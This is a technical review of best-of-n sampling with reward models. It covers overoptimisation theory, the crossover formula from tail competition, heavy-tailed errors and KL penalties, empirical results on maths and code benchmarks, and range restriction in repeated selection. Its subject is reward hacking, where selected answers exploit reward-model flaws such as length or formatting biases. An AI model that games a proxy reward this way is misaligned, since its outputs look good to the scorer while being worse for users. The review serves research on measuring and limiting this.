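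This may be how reward models fail on unusual answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributed most of its b term to such failures. A reward model probably makes large errors in both directions when it scores a kind of answer that its training comparisons did not include. The badly overrated answers collect at the highest scores, and the badly underrated ones are never chosen. If unusual answers are also worse than average, the calibration curve turns down.

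### Two competing groups of answers

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions whose answers are either correct or incorrect. The scores of correct and incorrect answers have different distributions. Best-of-n succeeds when the top correct answer outscores the top incorrect one, so the result depends on the upper tails of both distributions.

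In the main example, correct and incorrect answers both have normally distributed scores. Going from one sample to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time, because selection matters only when exactly one of the two is correct. With normal scores, this happens when correct answers have the higher average. With enough samples, the selected answer almost always comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, whatever the averages are. Together, the two conditions give four patterns of accuracy as the number of samples grows.

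| Group with the higher average score | Group with the more variable scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | rises towards 100% |
| Correct | Incorrect | rises, then falls towards zero |
| Incorrect | Correct | falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | falls towards zero |

If the standard deviations are equal, the highest-scoring answer at large n almost always comes from the group with the higher average. No other pattern is possible with normal scores, because the logarithm of the odds that an answer is correct is a quadratic function of its score. The calibration curve therefore changes direction at most once, and so does V.

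The second pattern, overoptimisation, only requires scores to vary more among incorrect answers than among correct ones. It can occur without heavy tails, and even if incorrect answers don't score higher on average. This difference in variation is plausible because there are usually many more ways to be wrong than to be right.

Even in the favourable first pattern, an imperfect reward model wastes many samples. A perfect selector fails only if all n answers are incorrect, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with n. Yano and colleagues show that when scores are normally distributed and vary more among correct answers than incorrect ones, the reward model's failure rate shrinks only roughly as a negative power of n.

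### When do incorrect answers take over?

The highest of n normal scores is roughly the average plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Write μ_c and σ_c for the average and standard deviation of correct answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w for those of incorrect answers. Yano and colleagues set the two approximate maxima equal,

μ_c + σ_c √(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 log n)

and solve for n to find the crossover:

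n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.2, n* is about 270,000. It falls to about 259 at 1.3 and about 7 at 1.5. The formula divides the difference in means by the difference in standard deviations, squares the result and then exponentiates it, so a small error in estimating either standard deviation can change n* by orders of magnitude.

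Yano and colleagues point out that n* is a first approximation to the crossover, not the exact n that gives the highest accuracy. The distinction can matter a lot. The next table compares n* with a direct numerical calculation from the V(n) formula, assuming that half of all answers are correct.

| Standard deviation of incorrect answers | n* | Best n | Accuracy at the best n | n at which accuracy is back to 50% |
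|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 259 | about 15 | 71% | about 3,400 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 5 | 64% | about 60 |

In the first row, sampling 259 answers takes 17 times as much work as sampling the best n and gives 64% accuracy instead of 71%. Accuracy peaks before n* because it starts to fall once extra samples land mostly on the falling part of the calibration curve, well before incorrect answers catch up with correct ones. The true crossover comes much later than n* because √(2 log n) overstates the expected maximum. For 100 draws, it gives 3.03, but the true value is 2.51.

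The formula also leaves out how many answers are correct. If p is the share of correct answers, about np samples compete on one side and n(1 − p) on the other. Yano and colleagues give a version that allows for this:

μ_c + σ_c √(2 log(np)) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 log(n(1 − p)))

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, the solution is about 520 samples if half the answers are correct and about a million if 90% are. If only 10% are correct, there is no solution, because the incorrect answers are so numerous that the best of them outscores the best correct answer from the start. A few extra samples still help in that case, since correct answers score higher on average, but accuracy can never exceed 23%, the highest point of the calibration curve. Allowing for the share of correct answers changed accuracy very little in Yano and colleagues' early-stopping method, which is based on n* and covered in a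 later section.

Finally, the value of n* depends on scores staying normally distributed far into the upper tail, where there are few answers to check this against. The broader argument doesn't need normal scores, because for almost any continuous distributions, the group whose upper tail extends further supplies the top-scoring answer at large n. A heavy tail can even help if it belongs to the correct answers.

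### Heavy tails as an explanation

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already studied heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They too treat the score as quality plus an independent error, but instead of picking the best of n, they keep every answer that scores above a threshold and raise the threshold. The two methods have the same limit as the threshold and n increase, because both come to depend only on the very top of the calibration curve.

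They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the average quality of the surviving answers returns to that of ordinary answers. They also prove that if large errors become rare faster than under any exponential distribution, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the survivors grows without limit. These results match the heavy-tailed and normal cases above, except for the assumption about the range of quality.

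Laplace errors satisfy neither condition, so the plateau they produce does not contradict the theorems. A plateau can occur even when quality is unbounded. If quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the error is a standard Laplace variable, selection can raise average quality by at most one standard deviation.

The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* makes the same argument about tails, using "catastrophic" to mean losing all the gain from selection, not doing worse than random. It explains that it assumes independence because earlier work had already shown how pursuing one goal can damage another, and it seemed more interesting that selection can fail even when error and quality are unrelated.

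Kwa and colleagues mainly study training with a penalty on KL divergence, which is meant to keep the trained model close to the original. The penalty may not work when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose training raises the total probability of all answers scoring above some large value t from p to c/t. The average score then rises by at least about c, while the KL divergence is at most about c/t times log(1/p). With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. A model can therefore reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the original and no gain in quality. Best-of-n cannot shift probability in this way, because its weights depend only on rank.

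The remedies differ for the same reason. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed score would prevent this failure in training. Squashing the scores into a fixed range doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, because best-of-n uses only their order. Whether best-of-n will pick worse answers as n grows depends on how quality is related to rank, which a histogram of proxy scores alone can't show.

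Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. The scores were close to normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would score as highly as possible. The highest-scoring text they found was only about two points above the average, and the chat model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats from that model.

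These results do not explain why overoptimisation occurred in the 2022 experiment, because light-tailed, independent errors should not cause it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on answer quality. Alternatively, they say, a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

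Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which errors average zero at every quality level and are never heavy-tailed, but the gain from selection is still limited. Quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores answers perfectly if their quality is more than one standard deviation from the mean, and makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the rest. At very high scores, nearly every answer has quality within one standard deviation of the mean and a large error. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0. It should be 1, because the better answers within that range need smaller errors to reach the same score. Either way the gain is limited, whereas with independent normal errors it would grow forever. The two papers from 2026 use this kind of dependence between errors and quality to explain decline in general.

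### Is a decline inevitable?

In their main theorem, Khalaf and colleagues claim that for any bounded measure of true quality, V(n) either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This allows the same four patterns as the two-group model, including steady improvement. So although the theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", it does not imply that more samples must eventually do harm.

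The claim conflicts with the result of Gui and colleagues, who allow V to turn as many times as Q does. A small example settles the matter. Let answers have quality 1 if their rank is between 0.6 and 0.9 or above 0.99, and quality 0 otherwise. Then

V(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Answers sampled | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.63 |

Quality rises, falls and rises again, so the theorem is false as stated. The proof uses a result about averaging a fixed function with changing weights, but the function in the proof also changes with n. The conclusion holds if the calibration curve changes direction at most once, as it does in the two-group model with normal scores.

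Khalaf and colleagues' rule for telling the four patterns apart needs a similar correction. It uses the slope of the calibration curve at the lowest and highest ranks. The slope at the highest ranks determines what happens at large n, but whether a second sample helps depends on the whole curve, not just the slope at the lowest ranks. If Q rises over the lowest 1% of ranks and then falls steadily, the rule predicts an initial improvement, but V(n) falls from the first extra sample.

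Several turns are most likely to appear in averages over different kinds of prompts. Gui and colleagues point out that calibration curves may peak at one rank for easy prompts and at another for hard prompts, so the average curve can have more than one peak even if each prompt's curve has only one. A developer who stops at the first decline in the average may then miss a later, higher peak. In the example above, this would happen to a developer who stopped after four samples.

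## How often do current reward models fail at large sample sizes?

OpenAI came across the decline on school mathematics in 2021, a year before its experiment with gold reward models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that researchers still use. They trained a verifier, a reward model that estimates the chance that a solution is correct. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer, without using human preferences.

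With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on new problems rose as the number of sampled solutions per problem increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a wide enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, and they used 100 solutions for most of their tests. The verifier was trained on correctness instead of preferences, but this did not prevent the decline. The correctness labels were also imperfect, because some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The researchers suspected that verifiers often relied on fairly coarse cues, since a verifier could work well even when it was much smaller than the model whose solutions it judged.

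Later studies use the same approach with other pools of answers. Researchers generate a single pool of many answers to each problem, mark each answer as right or wrong, score it with a reward model, and calculate best-of-n accuracy from the scored pools.

### Ten thousand answers per problem

Yano and colleagues used a public collection with 10,000 answers to each problem. It covers school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests, and contains 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model that answered it. They scored the answers with six reward models near the top of RewardBench 2, a public ranking. Four were from the Skywork series, one was from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was RAMO, which has 8 billion parameters. For each sample size n, they drew n answers at random 1,000 times and averaged the results.

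If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a perfect selector's success rate (pass@n) rises from 3% with 32 answers to over 99.9% with 8,192. In the settings that Yano and colleagues plotted, pass@n rose quickly, while best-of-n rose more slowly, levelled off or fell, so the gap between them often widened with n. The next table gives average accuracy over all the problem–model pairs for four of the reward models.

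| Reward model | n = 32 | n = 512 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 35.5% | 37.3% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.5% |
| Skywork, 8 billion (Qwen version) | 33.5% | 37.3% | 39.5% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 31.5% | 33.4% | 34.3% |

None of these averages fell at any of the nine sample sizes tested. But increasing the number of samples 256-fold raised them by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

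Yano and colleagues also give results for a subset of problems on which best-of-n overoptimises. On these, accuracy fell from 15.7% at n = 32 to 4.9% at n = 8,192 with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and from 19.0% to 5.7% with the Allen Institute model. They do not explain how they chose the subset. If they chose problems because accuracy had fallen, the figures show that such problems exist but not how common they are. Accuracy at n = 8,192 also depends largely on whether one answer per problem is right, because more than half of the draws of that size from a pool of 10,000 include the pool's highest-scoring answer.

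For individual problems, the paper predicts how accuracy will change with more samples instead of counting declines. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of all cases, they had the higher average but incorrect answers had more variable scores, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall in the two-group model with normal scores. Another 18% met the condition for steady improvement. In the remaining 11%, incorrect answers had the higher average, so even a second sample should reduce accuracy.

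Averages can still be rising at n = 8,192 even though 71% of cases are predicted to decline eventually, because the decline may come very late. The next table shows some of the published means and variances and the crossover n* they imply. Each reward model has its own scale, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Problems and answering model | Reward model | Mean score, correct / incorrect | Variance, correct / incorrect | Implied n* |
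|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | RAMO | −2.8 / −4.0 | 0.49 / 1.4 | about 20 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | Skywork 8B (Qwen) | 6.4 / 2.5 | 2.2 / 7.5 | about 120 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | RAMO | −2.1 / −3.2 | 2.0 / 4.3 | about 4 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | Skywork 4B | 17 / 11 | 35 / 22 | none |
| MATH, Pythia 12B | RAMO | −5.4 / −7.3 | 3.7 / 6.9 | about 40 |
| MATH, Pythia 12B | Skywork 8B (Qwen) | −0.8 / −5.2 | 19 / 20 | over 10⁸⁰ |

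Incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16 of the 18 combinations that Yano and colleagues report, but the size of the difference strongly affects how many samples it takes to reach the crossover. The reward model RAMO has a large difference in all three settings, and they found overoptimisation particularly often with it. In the last row the two variances are almost equal, so reaching the crossover would take more samples than anyone will ever draw. These figures summarise many problems, so the implied n* is only a rough guide to any one of them.

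Variance is also an imperfect guide to the upper tail. On GSM8K, for all six reward models, the scores of incorrect answers stretch further below their average than above it. Much of their extra variance therefore comes from very low scores, which best-of-n never selects. On MATH problems answered by Pythia 12B, incorrect answers have the longer tail above the average for four of the six models, so variance understates the upper tail. Normal distributions often fit poorly too. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model in that setting, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test on 41% of problems for correct answers and 9% for incorrect answers. The 71% is best read as the share of cases with a warning sign.

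### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

The second study used smaller pools and more reward models. It used the benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which has 32 answers to each prompt and about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions, and MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises marked by automated tests. Four language models each answered about a quarter of the prompts. Gui and colleagues took the scores of 13 reward models, with 1.8 to 340 billion parameters, which gave 65 combinations of reward model and task.

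For each combination, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt with the accuracy of all 32. The top four were less accurate than the full 32 in six combinations, all on MBPP+. The table shows how often each of these reward models scored a correct program above an incorrect one, and how much accuracy fell between the best n and n = 32.

| Reward model | Correct program scored higher | Best n | Fall by n = 32 (percentage points) |
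|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |

Only Eurus showed a statistically reliable rise followed by a fall, and the 95% interval for the fall was 1.8 to 10.0 points. The last four reward models ranked correct programs below incorrect ones more often than not, so selection made results worse from the second sample onwards. This is a simpler failure than overoptimisation, and an ordinary test of ranking accuracy on code would have revealed it. Tests on held-out prompts confirmed the losses for Eurus, Starling, the larger InternLM2 and Nemotron, but the other two losses could be due to chance. Nemotron was the largest of the 13 models, so size did not prevent these losses.

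The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The four programs Eurus scored highest were 13 percentage points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. With Claude 3 Haiku, best-of-32 also fell 18 points from its peak. The other five reward models in the table also did well with some language models and badly with others. A developer who switches language models therefore cannot assume that a previously safe sample size is still safe.

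The incorrect programs that reached the top four were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to have valid syntax, a description of what the function does and explanatory text around the code. Gui and colleagues caution that these are only correlations. A crude baseline that rewards verbosity, which Frick and colleagues included in the benchmark, may help explain why reward models might do worst on code. On the four other tasks, it picked the correct answer over an incorrect one 48% to 52% of the time, close to chance, but on MBPP+ it did so only 31% of the time. If the longer program is usually the wrong one, a bias towards length that does little harm on other tasks would cause many more errors on code.

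### Mathematics with 256 answers

Gui and colleagues also generated larger pools of their own. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and 1,319 problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers: three from Skywork, with 1, 3 and 4 billion parameters, and one from the Tulu 3 project, with 8 billion.

When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, as in normal use, none of the eight curves fell reliably. The largest fall from a peak to n = 256 was 0.7 percentage points, well within chance variation. Extra samples often didn't help, though. On GSM8K, all four curves peaked between 12 and 24 answers and then stayed roughly flat. On MATH-500, only the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model was still improving at 256.

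The researchers then removed the question and gave the reward models the answer alone. Seven of the eight curves still showed no reliable fall, but accuracy with Tulu on MATH-500 peaked at n = 4 and had dropped 6 percentage points by n = 256. Two further tests on the same answers are evidence against the obvious explanation, that a reward model cannot judge an answer without its question. In one, the text "[Question omitted]" replaced the question, and in the other each answer came with the wrong question.

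| What Tulu received | Correct answer scored higher | Best n | Fall by n = 256 (points) | Accuracy of top 1% minus average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 | +5.4 |
| Answer alone | 58% | 4 | 6.0 | −3.1 |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8 | +4.9 |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0 | +2.3 |

Only the fall in the second row is statistically reliable. The decline vanished with the placeholder, although the placeholder contains no more information about the problem than a blank does. The difference lies in the format, because reward models learn from conversations in which a user asks and an assistant replies, and in the answer-alone test the answer took the place of the user's message. A change in how developers format the text can evidently move the peak from dozens of answers to a handful.

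Some of the decline may also reflect formatting. The marking program looks for a final answer in a box and compares it with the key. Tulu's top 1% of answers contained a box 8 percentage points more often than the rest when the question was present, but 3 points less often when the answer stood alone. Across the four tests, the accuracy of the top 1% rises and falls with this difference. What looks like good or bad mathematical judgement may therefore partly be a tendency to reward or penalise boxed answers.

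### The highest-scoring wrong answers are mostly rare ones

A third study, *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), examined which wrong answers reward models pick. It sampled up to 128 answers to each MATH-500 problem from two small language models and scored them with two Skywork reward models, one that scores whole answers and one that scores each reasoning step. Accuracy levelled off at about 30 answers, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples kept growing.

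As n grew, Li and colleagues counted more cases where a new, incorrect answer replaced a correct one. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and ignores scores, produced fewer of these switches. Since overall accuracy was flat, about as many switches must have gone from incorrect to correct.

The researchers then took the highest-scoring incorrect answer to each problem and counted how many samples reached the same final answer. For most problems the count was below five, and at n = 128 it was usually below three. Common incorrect answers seldom received the top score. Li and colleagues think this is because reward models learn from a limited set of answer pairs, so uncommon mistakes are likely to be unlike anything in the training data.

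The counts alone do not establish this. If a model makes dozens of different mistakes on a problem, most of its incorrect answers are rare, and the top-scoring one will probably be rare even if the reward model handles rare and common mistakes equally well. A test that varied sampling temperature, which controls how often a language model picks less likely words, gives some further support. Raising the temperature produced more varied mistakes and lowered best-of-n accuracy, while majority-voting accuracy and the share of problems with a correct answer in the pool held steady except at high temperatures.

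If the explanation is right, it accounts for failures that appear only at large n. Suppose a language model makes a particular mistake once in a thousand answers, and the reward model scores that mistake above every correct answer. The chance that the mistake appears at least once is 3% with 32 answers, 12% with 128, 63% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 10,000. One appearance is enough for it to be chosen, even if half the samples give the correct answer, because best-of-n ignores how many samples agree.

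However, a rare answer is not always wrong, because correct answers to hard problems are also rare. Best-of-n did better than majority voting on hard problems and worse on easy ones. Which method does better also depends on the reward model. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, majority voting over 32 answers got 57% right. Best-of-32 got 47% with the reward model that scores whole answers and 62% with the one that scores steps.

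### Why the studies seem to disagree

Yano and colleagues describe decline as frequent, and Gui and colleagues describe it as rare. Much of the difference arises because Yano and colleagues look at problems one at a time, while Gui and colleagues average over hundreds of prompts. When n reaches the size of the pool, best-of-n always returns the top-scoring answer, so accuracy on a single problem ends at either 100% or zero. Accuracy therefore eventually declines on every problem that has some correct answers but an incorrect top scorer. In an average, gains on other problems cancel some of these losses. Suppose accuracy starts at 50% on each of 100 problems, then rises to 100% on 40 of them, falls to zero on 30, and stays the same on the rest. The average rises to 55%, although 30 problems have got worse. The two studies largely agree on averages, since the four curves that Yano and colleagues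 tabulate also keep rising.

The statistical standards also differ. Yano and colleagues apply a condition on means and variances, which can hold long before any decline is visible. Gui and colleagues count a decline only if the 95% interval for the fall, adjusted for choosing the peak after seeing the results, lies entirely above zero. With about 500 prompts, this test misses small declines. The interval for Eurus extended about 4 points either side of the estimate, so the test would probably have missed a true fall of 2 or 3 points. Finding no reliable fall therefore doesn't establish that accuracy held up.

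The choice of prompts may also matter. Frick and colleagues discarded every prompt that a language model had always or never answered correctly, and most of those with under 10% or over 90% correct answers. The discarded hard prompts give incorrect answers the most chances to receive the top score. The studies also differ in their reward models and tasks, and the results for RAMO and MBPP+ show how much a single reward model or task can change the results. None of the studies used answers from the strongest language models of 2026, so they cannot provide a failure rate for those models.

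The largest difference is in the range of n. A fault confined to the top one in 10,000 answers can ruin best-of-10,000, but it changes the accuracy of best-of-32 by at most 0.3 percentage points, far too little for a test with 500 prompts to detect. Gui and colleagues also prove that, for any curve measured up to a given n, there is a possible reward model that matches it as closely as one likes over that range but does no better than choosing an answer at random at some larger n. A curve still rising at n = 32 is therefore no evidence that best-of-n will keep working at n = 10,000.

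## Do the survivors of repeated selection become equally good?

Selection can run in rounds. A judge discards some of the answers, judges the rest again, and continues until one remains. A simple argument suggests that each round achieves less than the one before:

1. Each round removes weaker answers.
2. The answers that remain are therefore closer in merit.
3. The smaller the difference between two answers, the less reliably a judge picks the better one.
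4. Late rounds therefore approach coin flips, and further selection adds little.

This account assumes that the judge selects answers on merit, but a reward model selects them by score, which can differ from merit. If the surviving answers were equally good, losing discrimination would be harmless, because choosing between them at random would not lower quality.

In *Selection by pairwise comparisons with limited resources*, Laureti, Mathiesen and Zhang make a version of the argument for objects of any kind. Suppose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a judge prefers an object of quality a to one of quality b with probability a/(a + b). This is the Bradley–Terry model, with each score equal to the logarithm of the quality. If elimination works perfectly, the objects have qualities between 0.9 and 1 when a tenth of them remain, and between 0.99 and 1 when a hundredth remain.

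An object of quality 1 beats one of quality 0.9 in 52.6% of comparisons, and one of quality 0.99 in only 50.3%. The number of comparisons it takes to separate two objects grows as 1/ε², where ε is the difference between their chances of winning, so the first pair takes roughly 360 comparisons and the second roughly 40,000.

Two assumptions behind these figures do not hold for a reward model: that elimination follows true quality, and that errors are independent between comparisons, so they average out over enough repeats. A reward model that gives a text the same score every time makes the same error every time.

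Repeating comparisons helps somewhat when a judge's verdicts vary, but the gains may soon level off. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a tournament in which a language model judges candidate programs for olympiad problems. Ten games per candidate gave a better final result than one, but more than ten added little. The paper suggests that the judge may have reached the limit of what it can recognise.

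### Do the top scores bunch together?

Step 2 is about merit, but a developer sees the score. Whether the best scores get closer together as n grows depends on how the upper tail of the score distribution thins out. Nagaraja, Bharath and Zhang (2017), in *Spacings Around An Order Statistic*, derive the limiting behaviour of the gaps between the highest values in a sample. The table gives the expected gap between the top two scores for four distributions. Each column has its own units, so only the trend down a column is meaningful.

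| Answers sampled | Even spread from 0 to 1 | Normal, standard deviation 1 | Exponential, mean 1 | Heavy tail, chance of exceeding x is 1/x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 0.059 | 0.48 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.36 | 1 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.29 | 1 | 28 |

The values in the normal column follow from the expected maximum. The last of n samples has a 1/n chance of being the highest, and if it is, it raises the maximum by the gap between the top two. The expected gap is therefore n times the increase in the expected maximum from n − 1 samples to n.

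With an upper limit on scores, as in the first column, the best scores get closer together near the limit as more answers are sampled. Normal scores also get closer together at the top, but very slowly. *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (2020) includes a proof that even the largest gap between neighbouring scores in a normal sample shrinks towards zero. For exponential scores, the expected gap between the top two stays constant. *A Spacing Estimator* (2026) derives the expected gap below the i-th lowest of n exponential values as 1/(λ(n − i + 1)), where 1/λ is the mean, so the expected gap below the highest value is 1/λ for any n. With a heavy tail, the gap between the top two scores keeps growing.

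The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined had roughly normal scores, so the gaps between their top scores should shrink slowly as more answers are sampled. If score and quality are jointly normal with correlation r = 0.7, the top scorer of 1,000 answers is better than the runner-up about 58% of the time. With a million answers, this is still about 55%.

The gap between the top scores doesn't measure how close the answers are in quality. If every normally distributed score s is replaced by eˢ, the scores become heavy-tailed and the gap grows with n instead of shrinking, even though the answers and their ranking haven't changed.

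Survivors can have similar scores without being similarly good, and coarse scores show this most clearly. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) applied best-of-n to image generation, with a vision-language model scoring each image from 1 to 10. At least two images tied for the top score on over 80% of prompts, and 20 or more tied on about 30%. The paper describes selection among the tied images as "effectively random".

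They then had the same model compare leading images in pairs. The more comparisons they allowed, the better the chosen images scored on a separate measure of how well an image matches its prompt. If the tied images had been equally good, more comparisons among them would not have raised the score. Some of the improvement may have come from images just below the top mark, which were also compared, but in that case some better images had received lower marks than worse ones.

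*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a finer scoring scale separates candidate solutions better, so some ties occur because the scale is too coarse, not because the candidates are equally good.

Rawal and colleagues also suspect that ImageReward, a widely used image reward model, almost immediately stops distinguishing between images. When it chose the images, the winner's average score rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 with the first batch, then stayed flat for the rest of the five minutes allowed per prompt. They infer that ImageReward gives nearly identical scores to all later images. But this average tracks only the winner, so it shows only that later images rarely beat the early winner by much. That would also happen if most of them scored far lower.

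### Does merit bunch together?

In the jointly normal model, survivors do not become equally good, because quality is r times the score plus a remainder unrelated to the score. Quality has variance 1, of which r² comes from the score and 1 − r² from the remainder. With r = 0.7, the remainder accounts for 0.51 of the variance. Selecting on the score does not affect the remainder, so survivors vary in it as much as unselected answers do.

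Let u be the standard deviation of the survivors' scores, compared with 1 for all answers. Among the survivors,

variance of score = u²

covariance of score and quality = r u²

variance of quality = r²u² + 1 − r²

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between score and quality among survivors:

r′ = r u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. The reward model and the size of its errors stay the same, but the differences it can detect become smaller relative to those it cannot.

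u depends on how answers are selected. If answers are compared in pairs and the higher-scoring one always advances, each survivor after three rounds is the top scorer of its own group of eight. The best of eight standard normal draws has a variance of about 0.37, so u² ≈ 0.37 and r′ ≈ 0.51.

A reward model can also select one answer in eight by ranking the whole pool and keeping the top eighth. This narrows the scores more, because a mediocre answer can't survive by being in a weak group. *Response to genomic selection*, a paper on animal breeding, gives the formula for such a cut. Selection reduces the variance of a normal score by a fraction k = i(i − x), where x is the cut-off and i is the average score of those kept, both in standard deviations above the mean. For the top eighth, x = 1.15 and i = 1.65, so k = 0.82. That leaves u² = 0.18 and r′ = 0.39. The formula uses only the distribution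 of scores, so the reduction in variance is the same however accurate the scores are.

The next table shows more rounds of the knockout, with r = 0.7. The last two columns give the expected gain in quality from choosing between two survivors by one more match instead of at random.

| Rounds survived | Spread of scores | Spread of quality | Chance that the higher scorer is better | Gain from next match, reward model | Gain from next match, perfect judge |
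|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 72% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 67% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 63% | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 60% | 0.14 | 0.43 |

After ten rounds, which leave one answer in 1,024, the spread of scores has fallen by almost two thirds, but the spread of quality has fallen by only a quarter. The spread of quality can never fall below √0.51, or about 0.71, no matter how many rounds follow. Step 2 of the argument is therefore mostly wrong in this model. Step 4 is half right. Late matches do add less because the scores have converged, but the reward model still has a 60% chance of choosing correctly, well above the 50% of a coin flip. A perfect judge would still gain three times as much from the next match as the reward model does.

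The survivors of repeated selection become nearly equal in quality only when the reward model is close to perfect. A worse reward model leaves more variation among them. After three rounds, the spread of quality is 0.97 with r = 0.3 and 0.70 with r = 0.9.

Animal breeders have long dealt with the same problem, because they choose parents by predicted genetic merit and then have to predict merit again among the offspring. *Semi-parametric estimates of population accuracy and bias of predictions of breeding values* quotes an earlier definition of accuracy among selection candidates as "a property of a population, not of an individual". *Reliability of pedigree-based and genomic evaluations in selected populations* simulated about 20 generations of selection on predicted merit and found that reliabilities calculated for the original, unselected population considerably overestimated the reliability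 of selection by the end. Part of the loss of reliability came from inbreeding, which has no counterpart in choosing among answers, but much of it came from selection reducing the variation.

A developer who measures a reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers will likewise overestimate its accuracy on finalists. According to the formula, range restriction alone would lower accuracy from 75% to 62% among the top eighth at r = 0.7, so only a larger fall would be a sign that the reward model is especially bad at judging strong answers.

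These results depend on the remainder varying equally at every score, which is impossible when quality has a ceiling. If answers are either right or wrong and the reward model's errors are normally distributed, enough selection leaves almost only right answers, so the survivors do become equally good.

### When does the loss matter?

Suppose a reward model gives two finalists the same score. If an expert would give both 8 out of 10, the reward model's inability to choose between them is harmless. If the expert would give them 9 and 7, choosing at random yields 8 on average, one point less than a better judge would get by picking the 9. If the expert would give both 4, although the answers that survived earlier rounds averaged 6, selection has been harmful because it has favoured answers that exploit the reward model. The reward model's scores look the same in all three cases, so distinguishing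 them requires a judge with different errors to compare the finalists with each other and with answers from earlier rounds.

Losing the ability to distinguish candidates does little harm when the candidates are similar. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, chose among eight ways of running one 7-billion-parameter language model, which differed in sampling temperature, worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning. In one test, each candidate answered only eight questions, drawn separately from a large general-knowledge benchmark. The winner's measured accuracy exceeded the true accuracy of the best candidate by 19 percentage points on average. Yet the chosen candidate was only 2.5 points worse than the best one, and this was the largest gap among the nine sets of candidates tested with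 the same budget. Choosing on so few questions can lose so little accuracy only if most of the plausible winners are nearly equal. These candidates were settings of one model, though, and separate answers to a hard question can differ far more.

In the jointly normal model with r = 0.7, the loss of discrimination matters because the finalists still differ in quality. They are better than ordinary answers, and every further round helps a little, but the reward model misses most of the improvement that a perfect judge could get by choosing among them. Scoring them again with the same reward model would recover none of it.

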